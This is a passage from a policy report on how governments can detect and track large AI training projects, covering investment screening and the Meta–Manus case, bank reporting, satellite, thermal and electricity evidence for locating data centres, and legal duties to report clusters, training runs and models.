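| Outbound programme (US) | American investment in certain Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies | A notice up to 30 days after completion | Treasury bans some deals in advance and can force a sale |

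Governments can learn a lot from merger notices because the parties must hand over internal documents about the deal, but many AI investments don't require a notice. Securities without voting rights need no notice until the holder converts them into voting shares, so a cloud company can put billions into a developer through convertible notes before competition officials receive a notice. Officials can also demand information when no merger is pending, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in January 2024 when it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply details of their partnerships. Its staff report a year later described how developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on the investors' cloud services. The British competition authority spent more than a year examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI before deciding in March 2025 that it did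 not qualify for merger review.

The Treasury chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which includes several government departments. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that a 2018 law extended the committee's powers from takeovers to certain smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The law also made some filings compulsory. Most remain voluntary, though a buyer that doesn't file risks being ordered to sell later. CFIUS has no authority over an American fund's investment in an American developer. It also generally has none over a new data centre that a foreign company builds from scratch, unless the land is close to a sensitive site. In May 2025 the Treasury announced a plan to fast-track investors from allied countries, which Proskauer's *Treasury's Latest Moves* links to a wider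 policy of attracting allied capital.

British ministers can call in an unnotified deal up to five years after completion, and a deal that required approval but did not get it is void. The 25% trigger for compulsory filing still leaves a large gap, because ten foreign investors with 10% each could pay for a British AI company's entire cluster without any of them having to file. In the European Union, national governments screen investments and exchange information under a 2019 regulation. Negotiators agreed in December 2025 on a revision that would require every member state to screen investment in AI and some other fields, but only after an 18-month transition, so the older arrangements still applied in late 2026.

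### The American outbound programme

Only the US outbound investment programme uses training compute as a trigger. The US Treasury (2024) published the programme's rules in November 2024, and they took effect on 2 January 2025. An American who invests in a Chinese developer must notify the Treasury if the developer's AI system took more than 10^23 operations to train. The investment is illegal if training took more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Some intended uses trigger the rules regardless of compute. For example, investing in a developer of military AI is generally illegal, and investing in a developer of AI for controlling robots requires a notice.

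Both compute thresholds are low by the standards of 2026. Running at 40% of their maximum speed for 90 days, about 32 H100s would reach the lower threshold of 10^23 operations, and about 3,200 would reach the higher one of 10^25. The same run on 100,000 H100s would perform about 30 times as many operations as the higher threshold.

The Treasury relies on the investor to establish these facts rather than measuring them itself. The investor must make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", which can include questions to the company, written assurances and searches of commercial databases. Evasive answers count as a warning sign, and an investor who failed to ask may be treated as having had reason to know the facts. When a notice is due, it must give the value of the deal, the investor's stake and board seats, any commitment to invest more, the names of the Chinese company's managers and owners,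 and the activity that brought the deal under the rules. This is useful evidence of who owns and funds a project, but the investor does not have to report how much compute the company used.

The design also limits what the Treasury learns about the largest projects. Investors who obey the law do not invest in projects above 10^25 operations, so they have nothing to report. The notices therefore tend to cover mid-sized projects, where investment must be reported but is not banned. An ordinary bank loan does not count as an investment under the rules unless it carries rights typical of a shareholder, such as a share of profits or a board seat. Buying publicly traded shares usually does not count either. A Chinese project that paid for its chips with local loans, its parent's profits or state money would not appear in the Treasury's files.

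The US Treasury has received few notifications of outbound investments. Its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) puts the total at roughly 100 in 21 months, or about five a month, for AI and semiconductors together. The rules may have put investors off, few deals may have qualified, or some investors may not have reported. The first penalty is a little evidence for the last explanation. Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) reports that it was $200,000, for failing to notify the Treasury of an AI investment of about $92,000. The programme is also small. Congress authorised up to $150 million to run it, but Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) reports that the Treasury requested less than $10 million, with authority to hire seven more civilians.

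On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed to abolish the tiers for AI. The proposal would bar Americans from making a covered investment in a Chinese company that develops any "super intelligence system", the term that a September executive order requires in place of "artificial intelligence". Despite the name, this would include quite ordinary systems. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes the Treasury's reason for dropping the thresholds: "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". Training compute had been the easiest thing for an investor to ask about, but the Treasury no longer considers it a reliable way to identify advanced systems.

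If the proposal becomes law, the Treasury will block more money and receive fewer notices, because investors don't file notices for prohibited deals. It would try to make up for the lost information in other ways. Investors could ask for confidential, non-binding advice on a planned deal, and members of the public could submit evidence about a foreign company, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026). The Treasury might also publish a database of companies that the rules cover. The proposal would extend the programme to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under the Maduro government, and would expressly exempt ordinary bank lending, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Comments are due by 7 December 2026. Congress called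 for a final rule by 13 March 2027, according to K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). The compute thresholds remain in force until a new rule takes effect.

### What governments learned about Manus

Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, makes an AI agent, a program that independently carries out tasks such as research or building an app. The company attracted wide attention in March 2025 with a demonstration video. Soon afterwards, the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it.

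Benchmark did not notify the US Treasury, which sent the firm an inquiry only after other technology investors had publicly criticised the deal, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025). Benchmark's lawyers had two reasons for thinking no notice was due. First, Manus built its product on existing models, including Anthropic's Claude and models from Alibaba, rather than training its own, though it fine-tuned some of them (trained them further for its own purposes). Second, its parent company, Butterfly Effect, was incorporated in the Cayman Islands and had employees in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China.

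The lawyers could have been wrong on both points. The rules treat a "substantive modification" of someone else's model as development and exempt fine-tuning only when it is strictly for internal, non-commercial use, but Manus was selling a product. A Cayman company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or main place of business is in China, or if Chinese citizens who are not US residents own at least half of it. To settle the matter, the Treasury would have needed the shareholder list and some technical detail about the fine-tuning. The first argument would probably fail under the 2026 proposal, since Holland & Knight say a company that "enhances or extends the capability" of another firm's model would count as a developer.

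Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025. On 29 December Meta announced that it was buying the company for a reported $2 billion or more. American merger officials may not have been notified even of a deal this large. In 2025 the purchase of a foreign company was exempt from notification if its American sales and American assets were each within $126.4 million. Manus had reported annual recurring revenue of $100 million, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, so its American sales were probably under the limit. CFIUS had little reason to get involved because the buyer was American. The outbound programme might have applied, depending on who owned Manus, but it exempts deals in which an American buyer acquires all the Chinese holders' shares.

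China's government was the one that acted. Its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, opened a security review of Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus in January 2026. The formal procedure allows 15 working days for a first look, 30 for a general review and 60 or more for a special one. On 27 April the agency prohibited the deal in a single sentence and told the parties to withdraw from it. The order did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), and it referred to the Manus "project" rather than to any legal entity, according to the law firm O'Melveny. This wording let officials apply the order to a Chinese business with a Cayman parent and a Singapore headquarters. Beijing had never publicly used this review mechanism before, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign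 investment security review*.

The agency gave no reasons. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, infers that it was worried about the transfer of agent technology developed in China, the loss of data and skilled staff, and the precedent of letting a company escape Chinese review by moving abroad. He also thinks officials did not want a leading Chinese AI company to strengthen an American one. These inferences are plausible, but the order neither confirms nor contradicts them.

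By then Meta had spent months integrating Manus's technology into its own products. In August Manus said it would become independent again and that it had to delete some users' data created since the acquisition, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. Meta would have found it harder to give back what its engineers had learned. Manus was still able to raise money, reportedly more than $500 million in October, according to NewsX's *MANUS RAISES MORE THAN $500 MLN AFTER UNWINDING META DEAL* (2026).

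The known interventions in both countries followed publicity. American officials reacted to a public argument about Benchmark, and China's review began after Meta had announced its purchase of Manus. A project that raised money quietly would have given officials less information. Manus's valuation was also a poor indicator of its compute, since the company reached $2 billion without training a frontier model of its own.

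### Copying anti-money-laundering methods

Anti-money-laundering (AML) laws already require banks to identify their customers, find out who owns any that are companies, watch for transactions that do not fit a customer's business and report suspicious ones to a government agency. An online post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, proposes a similar system to detect large training runs, which could one day help enforce an international limit on them. The system would combine company registers, customs records, building permits, job advertisements, satellite images and data on electricity and water into a single network of connected companies and sites.

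An AML system works because the law obliges banks to examine private records and report on them. The post borrows the name of AML but leaves out this legal duty, its most useful part, and the system it proposes would get all its information from open sources. The post does not mention what a bank would look for. Its author got the list of possible data sources from a GPT model and calls the whole idea "very raw".

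A version that did use banks would have to give them particular patterns to watch for, such as these:

- A new company with almost no revenue pays millions of dollars to server assemblers or resellers.
- A customer whose stated business has no need for AI servers, such as a furniture wholesaler, buys them anyway.
- Several companies that share directors or an address pay for servers, transformers and cooling equipment for the same site.
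- A third party pays for the servers, or the money passes through a country that the goods never enter.
- A company pays for data-centre space and a great deal of electricity but receives nothing from customers.

The last of these could help distinguish a project that is training models or using them internally from an ordinary cloud business, which satellite images cannot do. Asking banks to help also has some precedent. Since 2022 the US Treasury and the Commerce Department have asked them to report signs that customers are evading export controls, and payment records helped investigators in the Texas smuggling case.

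Unlike smuggling, however, building a data centre is legal, so a bank needs a rule that tells it which lawful purchases to report. The rule could be to report any customer that spends more than $100 million a year on AI servers and is not on an official list of known operators. But somebody would have to compile that list, and customers could stay below the limit by dividing their purchases among several banks. A hidden project would not stand out by its size alone. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion, about 0.4% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026. The bank may see only a payer, a payee, an amount and an invoice number, none of which shows whether the servers contain AI chips. In trade finance, where a bank guarantees payment for a shipment, the documents describe the goods, but a smuggler who falsifies shipping papers can falsify those too.

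Bank reports would work best against a private company that buys foreign chips through banks in cooperating countries. A government that wanted to hide its own project could pay domestic chip makers through a state bank, in its own currency, and the bank would be required to report the payments to that same government.

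## Finding the data centres: satellite images, heat and electricity

Even a government that can keep its payments secret has to put its chips in a building, supply them with electricity and remove their heat. Much of the electrical and cooling equipment stands outdoors, where commercial satellites can photograph it. Analysts can use the photographs to estimate how many chips the building could hold.

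### From an image to a number of chips

Most searches start with a news story, a permit or a social-media post that names a town or county. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that began when its analysts read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked through images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

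A data centre can look much like a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by the combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup diesel generators, and a substation, which converts electricity from high-voltage lines to a voltage the site can use.

The cooling equipment also allows an estimate of power, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The analyst identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and records the number and size of their fans. Using specifications for hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. It then estimates the site's IT power, the most that its computing equipment can draw:

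IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The analyst estimates the whole site's power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators.

The type of chip is harder to establish, because a picture of a finished building doesn't show what is inside. Epoch AI infers it from the owner and the date, assuming that chips go into use about three months after their sale. On that assumption, a Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025 probably contains Nvidia's B200. The number of chips is then

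number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead).

Server overhead covers the other components of an AI server, such as memory and network cards. IT overhead, usually 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. Finally, the analyst converts the number of chips into H100-equivalents based on their speed.

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good test of the method because its buildings have equal power but different chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists three working buildings and projects two more. The last column is power divided by compute.

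| Building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 2.0 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 1.6 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 0.7 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 0.3 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 0.2 |

The three working buildings have a combined 237 MW of power and computing capacity equal to 199,000 H100s, or 1.19 kW per H100-equivalent. An H100 uses up to 0.7 kW, or roughly 1.0 to 1.3 kW including its share of the rest of the server. The site's average falls within that range only by coincidence. No single building's figure does, because Google's older chips need more power than an H100 for the same work and its newer ones need less.

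The total is uncertain. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Omaha means between about 170 and 330 MW. If Epoch AI is right about the chip types, that range corresponds to 142,000 to 279,000 H100-equivalents. If building 3 instead held the same chips as building 2, the central estimate would fall from 199,000 to 136,000. More than half of the estimated compute is in building 3, which was almost complete in mid-May 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that it was working by the end of June. Epoch AI also labels Google DeepMind's use of the site as speculative.

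Cooling capacity can be a poor guide to a data centre's power. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. That would be enough for at least 175 MW of computing equipment, more than twice the 79 MW Epoch AI lists for each building. Epoch AI does not explain the difference. Google may have installed spare capacity or prepared for more powerful chips, and in either case the cooling towers would give only an upper limit on the building's power.

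Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. In other cases where it had a reference figure, its cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so this is weaker evidence of accuracy than a test on new sites would be.

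Estimates are more reliable when several kinds of evidence agree. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of each building's power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. It estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute in early December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a lower figure of 15%, which comes from earlier data and counts chips rather than their capacity.

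### What images showed at Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) compares images of two sites with what companies and officials said about them. Its author had annotated images for Epoch AI, so it is not a fully independent check on Epoch AI's method. The study focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and on ordinary daylight images. At a resolution of 50 cm, each pixel covers a 50 cm width of ground, so a car is about nine pixels long.

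| Feature | What the analyst looks for | Resolution needed | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site clearing | Bare ground, new roads, the outline of the site | 10 m | Any large building project looks similar |
| Data hall | The largest building, usually with a flat, pale roof | 50 cm | Warehouses, though these have loading bays instead of cooling equipment |
| Offices | A smaller building near the entrance or car park | 50 cm | Most industrial sites have one |
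| Substation | A grey lot with steel frames, transformers and cables | 50 cm | It may be indoors, especially in hot countries, or serve a neighbour |
| Gas turbines | Large units with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm | The power plant may be somewhere else |
| Backup generators | Rows of thin rectangles without fans | 50 cm | They look like shipping containers |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large fans | 50 cm | Air-cooled sites don't need them |
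| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans | Finer than 30 cm | Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors |

The first case is a 100 MW data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A free satellite image at 10-metre resolution from the previous day showed the outline of the site and the beginnings of a road, so the announcement was accurate. A sharper image from May showed construction yards there, but nothing in it identified the project as a data centre.

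Khazna's next announcement was less reliable. On 21 April 2025 it said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. A foreign government that relied on the original announcement would have expected the compute more than a year too early.

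The second case is xAI's original Colossus site in Memphis. The local electricity company had published capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW for two substations. A third was about the same size as the 150 MW one, so the Federation inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW. The electricity company's plans supported this inference. The cooling equipment gave a less precise estimate of between 200 and 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW.

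Permits were a poor guide to what xAI had installed. The Federation reports that the company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. xAI began to remove the extra ones after residents complained, and in July officials approved 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from October showed 12.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI compute, argued in late 2024 that images are of limited use for tracking it. According to the Federation's summary, they consider the number of chips, the type of chip and the power consumption all hard to extract. The Omaha example supports their point about chips, because buildings with the same estimated power differ almost threefold in compute. Their doubts about power seem too strong if the aim is a rough figure, since an estimate of 200 to 500 MW is enough to distinguish Colossus from a 30 MW site.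 However, that estimate is of capacity, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity.

Analysts knew where Ajman and Colossus were before they bought an image, so their success at these two sites is also little evidence that they could find unknown ones. The Federation itself considers daylight images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because the buildings can look too much like others.

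### How small a site satellites can detect

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how detection changes with size. They use about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, so a site with 10,000 needs about 10 MW. Their results for satellites, assuming that the owner is not trying to hide the site, are roughly these:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Can satellites detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling installations | Yes |
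| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much less reliably |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No, it fits in a 12-metre container |

The change at 10 MW is due to cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit in a building of about 2,000 m², but it needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 1 MW site can use air-cooled chillers, which look ordinary on a modest-sized building.

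The evidence that satellites work above 10 MW comes from one open classifier, Joshua Clymer's program for identifying data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that level, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Four sites are too few to show exactly where detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country. They acknowledge that a single analysis cannot establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

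Clymer's program found every data centre at 10 MW, but it was classifying images that someone had already selected. Epoch AI usually needs a news report or permit to know where to look, so it warns that it may never hear of some sites below 100 MW.

The amount of compute that fits under a 10 MW limit depends on how much power each unit of compute needs. At 0.7 kW per H100-equivalent, the figure for Omaha's third building, a 10 MW site would hold about 14,000 H100-equivalents. At 0.2 kW, the figure projected for the fifth building, it would hold about 50,000. If those projections are right, a site small enough to escape satellite detection in 2028 could have several times the compute that Koopmanschap and Barten consider detectable today.

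They are less confident about deliberate concealment. They think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. An owner trying to hide a site might start with an ordinary commercial design. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. The substation and generators may still reveal it, and Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as companies put more power into each building.

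### Heat images

Daylight images are good for following construction but poor for telling whether a finished building is in use, because little changes outside except the cars. Infrared cameras can help because they detect heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes them as particularly promising for finding concealed data centres.

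Low resolution has limited thermal imaging from satellites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives the width of the Landsat-8 satellite's thermal pixels as 100 metres. A 2,000 m² building covers only a fifth of one pixel. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has 3.5-metre pixels, so the same building would cover about 160 of them. The satellite works day and night, and DataCentreNews UK reports that a future group of satellites could photograph a site up to 20 times a day.

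SatVu's earlier satellite took a thermal image of a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to Payload, the company offers such images to investors who want to know when a data centre starts up, perhaps before its owner announces it. Computers that mine cryptocurrency also get hot, so a thermal image can show that a data centre is running but not whether it is training an AI model.

A long record of satellite images helps an analyst separate a new building's effect from the area's usual temperature. The Pulitzer Center reports that 25 years of images show a heat island around a data centre in Pando, Uruguay. But sunlight also warms roofs and paving, and wind and the type of cooling affect surface temperature, so it would be hard to estimate a data centre's power use reliably from these images.

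### Electricity records and building permits

An electricity company's meter records how much power a site uses, which satellite images can only suggest. The company's connection agreement states the most power the site may draw. A data centre typically has a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night.

Many other customers also have a steady load, including the smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals that Koopmanschap and Barten mention. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. An electricity company would therefore easily notice a 10 MW load but would struggle to tell what it was for. The records are most useful together with images, because the combination can reveal a building that looks like a warehouse but uses as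 much power as a small town.

Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that monitoring a data centre's total power use would be ineffective if the site also ran other power-hungry work. The owner could describe an AI load as something else, and no one could disprove this from the power readings alone.

An owner can avoid the meter by generating electricity on site. This is common enough in commercial projects that it may not arouse suspicion. But gas turbines are visible from above, as the Memphis photographs showed, and they need a supply of fuel.

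Requests for a grid connection can give earlier warning than meter readings, because developers make them before a building uses any power. In the United States, only some of these requests are public. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that public queues list developers of power plants but not of data centres, and that data-centre developers often work through obscure holding companies, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC. A regulator that could ask electricity companies for the requests would have a more complete list, though it might still have to find out who was behind each request.

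Building permits can contain details that images lack. Backup diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit in the United States, and Epoch AI uses these permits to learn the number and power of the generators planned for a site. Some applications also include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Generators often have enough capacity to run the whole site, so analysts can use their total capacity to check the cooling estimate. But the largest AI sites increasingly have too little backup to run the whole site, which would lead an analyst to underestimate their power capacity.

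Permits describe a developer's plans, which can change. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, for example, images showed that construction of the second phase had paused in January 2025. Local governments also differ in what they publish, so searching permits can work in one county but not in another.

### Underground, disguised and underwater sites

A state that wanted to hide a data centre could put it in a mine or an excavated cavity, generate its own electricity and pass off the construction as mining. Teague and colleagues consider this more practical than putting it under the sea, because technicians can still reach the machines. They think an ordinary industrial building would be even easier, because its owner could bring in equipment with normal deliveries and nobody would wonder why staff came and went.

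A data centre hidden in rock must still release its heat. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 150 MW, including servers and networks, and almost all of that would have to leave the site as heat through air or water. Vents, pipes or a warm river might therefore expose the site even if its buildings are invisible. Sensors on the ground could also detect vibrations from fans and compressors, although the owner could dampen the vibrations. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search, since someone must place them near the site.

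The sea would remove heat more discreetly. Teague and colleagues calculate how much a cluster on the seabed would warm the water passing over it:

temperature rise = waste heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing).

In one case, a 200 MW cluster 100 metres wide heats the top 10 metres of the sea. A current of 0.17 metres per second is enough to keep the temperature rise to about 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. In a calm lake, a 150 MW cluster could warm the surface by 0.7°C or more. HotSat-2 has fine resolution, but it would not help much at sea because it lacks the pair of infrared channels needed to measure water temperature accurately.

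Sound is only slightly more useful. The transformers of an underwater cluster would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating microphone could detect them from 5 to 20 km away. The microphone would therefore usually have to be within the owner's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. Ships' generators and wind farms hum at the same frequencies, so the listener would probably need sonar to establish what was there.

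Construction would be easier to detect than operation. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables such a site needs. Most carry transponders that report their positions, and analysts can use radar satellites to search for ships whose transponders are switched off.

Maintenance is the greatest obstacle to an underwater project. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 47 interruptions a day. The operator could install spare equipment to compensate, but Teague and colleagues expect that only a rich state whose main aim was secrecy would accept the cost and delay.

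### What works without the host country's consent

Daylight, infrared and radar satellites can observe a site without the host country's permission. Clouds block daylight images, but radar works through clouds and at night, so it can follow construction in rainy regions. In nuclear monitoring, the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images routinely to check what states report and to plan inspections. A foreign government can also read published permits, company announcements and ship positions, though a secretive state will publish fewer of these.

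Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and can also take them from the side, but they need access to the country's airspace. Getting electricity records requires the electricity company's help, which a rival state can forbid. Ground sensors need someone to place them. A government could try to collect any of this information covertly, but it would risk exposure.

Inspections of suspect buildings provide much better evidence than images, but they also need the clearest consent. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose using satellite and infrared images to decide where inspectors should go. They expect this combination of images and inspections to be less effective for underwater sites and for any hidden site whose owner maintains strong security. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips instead of relying on detecting rogue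 data centres, though chips already sold are much harder to track.

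## Legal duties to report chips, training runs and models

A government can order a building's owner to disclose what is inside, which satellite images and electricity records can only suggest. How useful such a duty is depends largely on when the report is due. A report of a new cluster may arrive months before a model exists, whereas an incident report arrives after a model has done something. By late 2026, most of the duties in force in the United States and the European Union applied to the later stages of a project. Neither required companies to report clusters bought for domestic use.

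| What prompts the report | Instrument | Threshold | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring a cluster or planning a training run | Executive Order 14110 (US) | 10^20 operations per second; 10^26 operations | Owner or developer to the Commerce Department | Every quarter, under the 2024 proposal | $10,000 or a year in prison | Revoked in January 2025 |
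| Operating a large AI site | AI Environmental Impacts Act (US) | 50 MW | Operator to the Environmental Protection Agency | Every year | No amount set | Bill in Congress |
| Training a model | EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Developer to the European Commission | Two weeks after the developer meets the threshold or knows that it will | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force |
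| Using a model internally | SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | $1 million per violation | In force |
| Preparing a release | Executive Order 14409 (US) | A classified test of cyber capability | Developer to federal agencies | Up to 30 days before partners get access | None | Voluntary |
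| Preparing a release | Generative AI rules (China) | Public services that could influence opinion | Provider to the Cyberspace Administration | Before launch | Suspension of the service | In force |
| An incident | SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation | In force |
| An incident | RAISE Act (New York) | 10^26 operations | Developer to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
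| An incident | Super Intelligence Force's demand (US) | None stated | AI companies to federal officials | Immediately | None stated | No binding rule |

### The American plan to register clusters

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which told the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Companies that were developing a powerful general-purpose model, or intended to, had to describe their current and planned training, their security measures and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They also had to report who owned and held the model's *weights*, the parameters that training produces. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Together, the reports would have given officials good evidence of a project's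 existence, owner and use, and some evidence of its capability.

The order set temporary thresholds. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At 10^15 operations per second each, that is 100,000 H100s. If they ran at 40% of their maximum speed, they would reach the threshold for a model in

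10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days.

Some projects would have met only one of the thresholds. Ten thousand H100s would take 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, so their owner would have had to report the training run but not the cluster. The order also did not specify whether to count 8-bit or 16-bit operations when measuring a cluster. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so 50,000 chips might have been enough to meet the cluster threshold. Two data centres with 60,000 H100s each could have stayed below it on the 16-bit count, even if the developer used both for the same training run.

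The Commerce Department began collecting reports in January 2024 under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain controls over the economy. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) notes that the department would not name the companies that had to comply. In September, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a lasting system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* says that American companies would have reported every quarter and answered the bureau's questions. The reports would have covered plans for the next six months, early enough for officials to learn of many training runs before they began. The bureau expected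 no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds.

President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts. The bureau never issued a final rule. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try to require the reports again without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

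The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act (H.R. 9183 in the House, S. 4727 in the Senate), a bill in Congress, would restore a little of this information through environmental law. It covers any AI facility, or connected group of facilities, with a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW. Operators would report their facilities' environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency each year, and the agency would publish everything except confidential business information. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reports that a 2024 version was voluntary and had no power threshold. The new version provides for penalties once a report is six months late but sets no amount and authorises no extra funds. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will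 have to reintroduce it.

At about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, 50 MW can power 50,000 H100-equivalents, or 250,000 at the 0.2 kW each projected for Google's fifth Omaha building. Since 2024 the European Union has set a much lower threshold, requiring most data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use every year. Neither the European reports nor the proposed American ones would show whether a site was training a model.

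### Reports on training and internal use

The EU AI Act requires developers to report large training runs. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, meaning that it could do harm on a large scale, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The second condition can lead to earlier notice, because developers allocate chips long before a large run begins. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass 10^25 operations in about three days, so if the two weeks started only then, the developer might not notify the Commission until the third week of the run.

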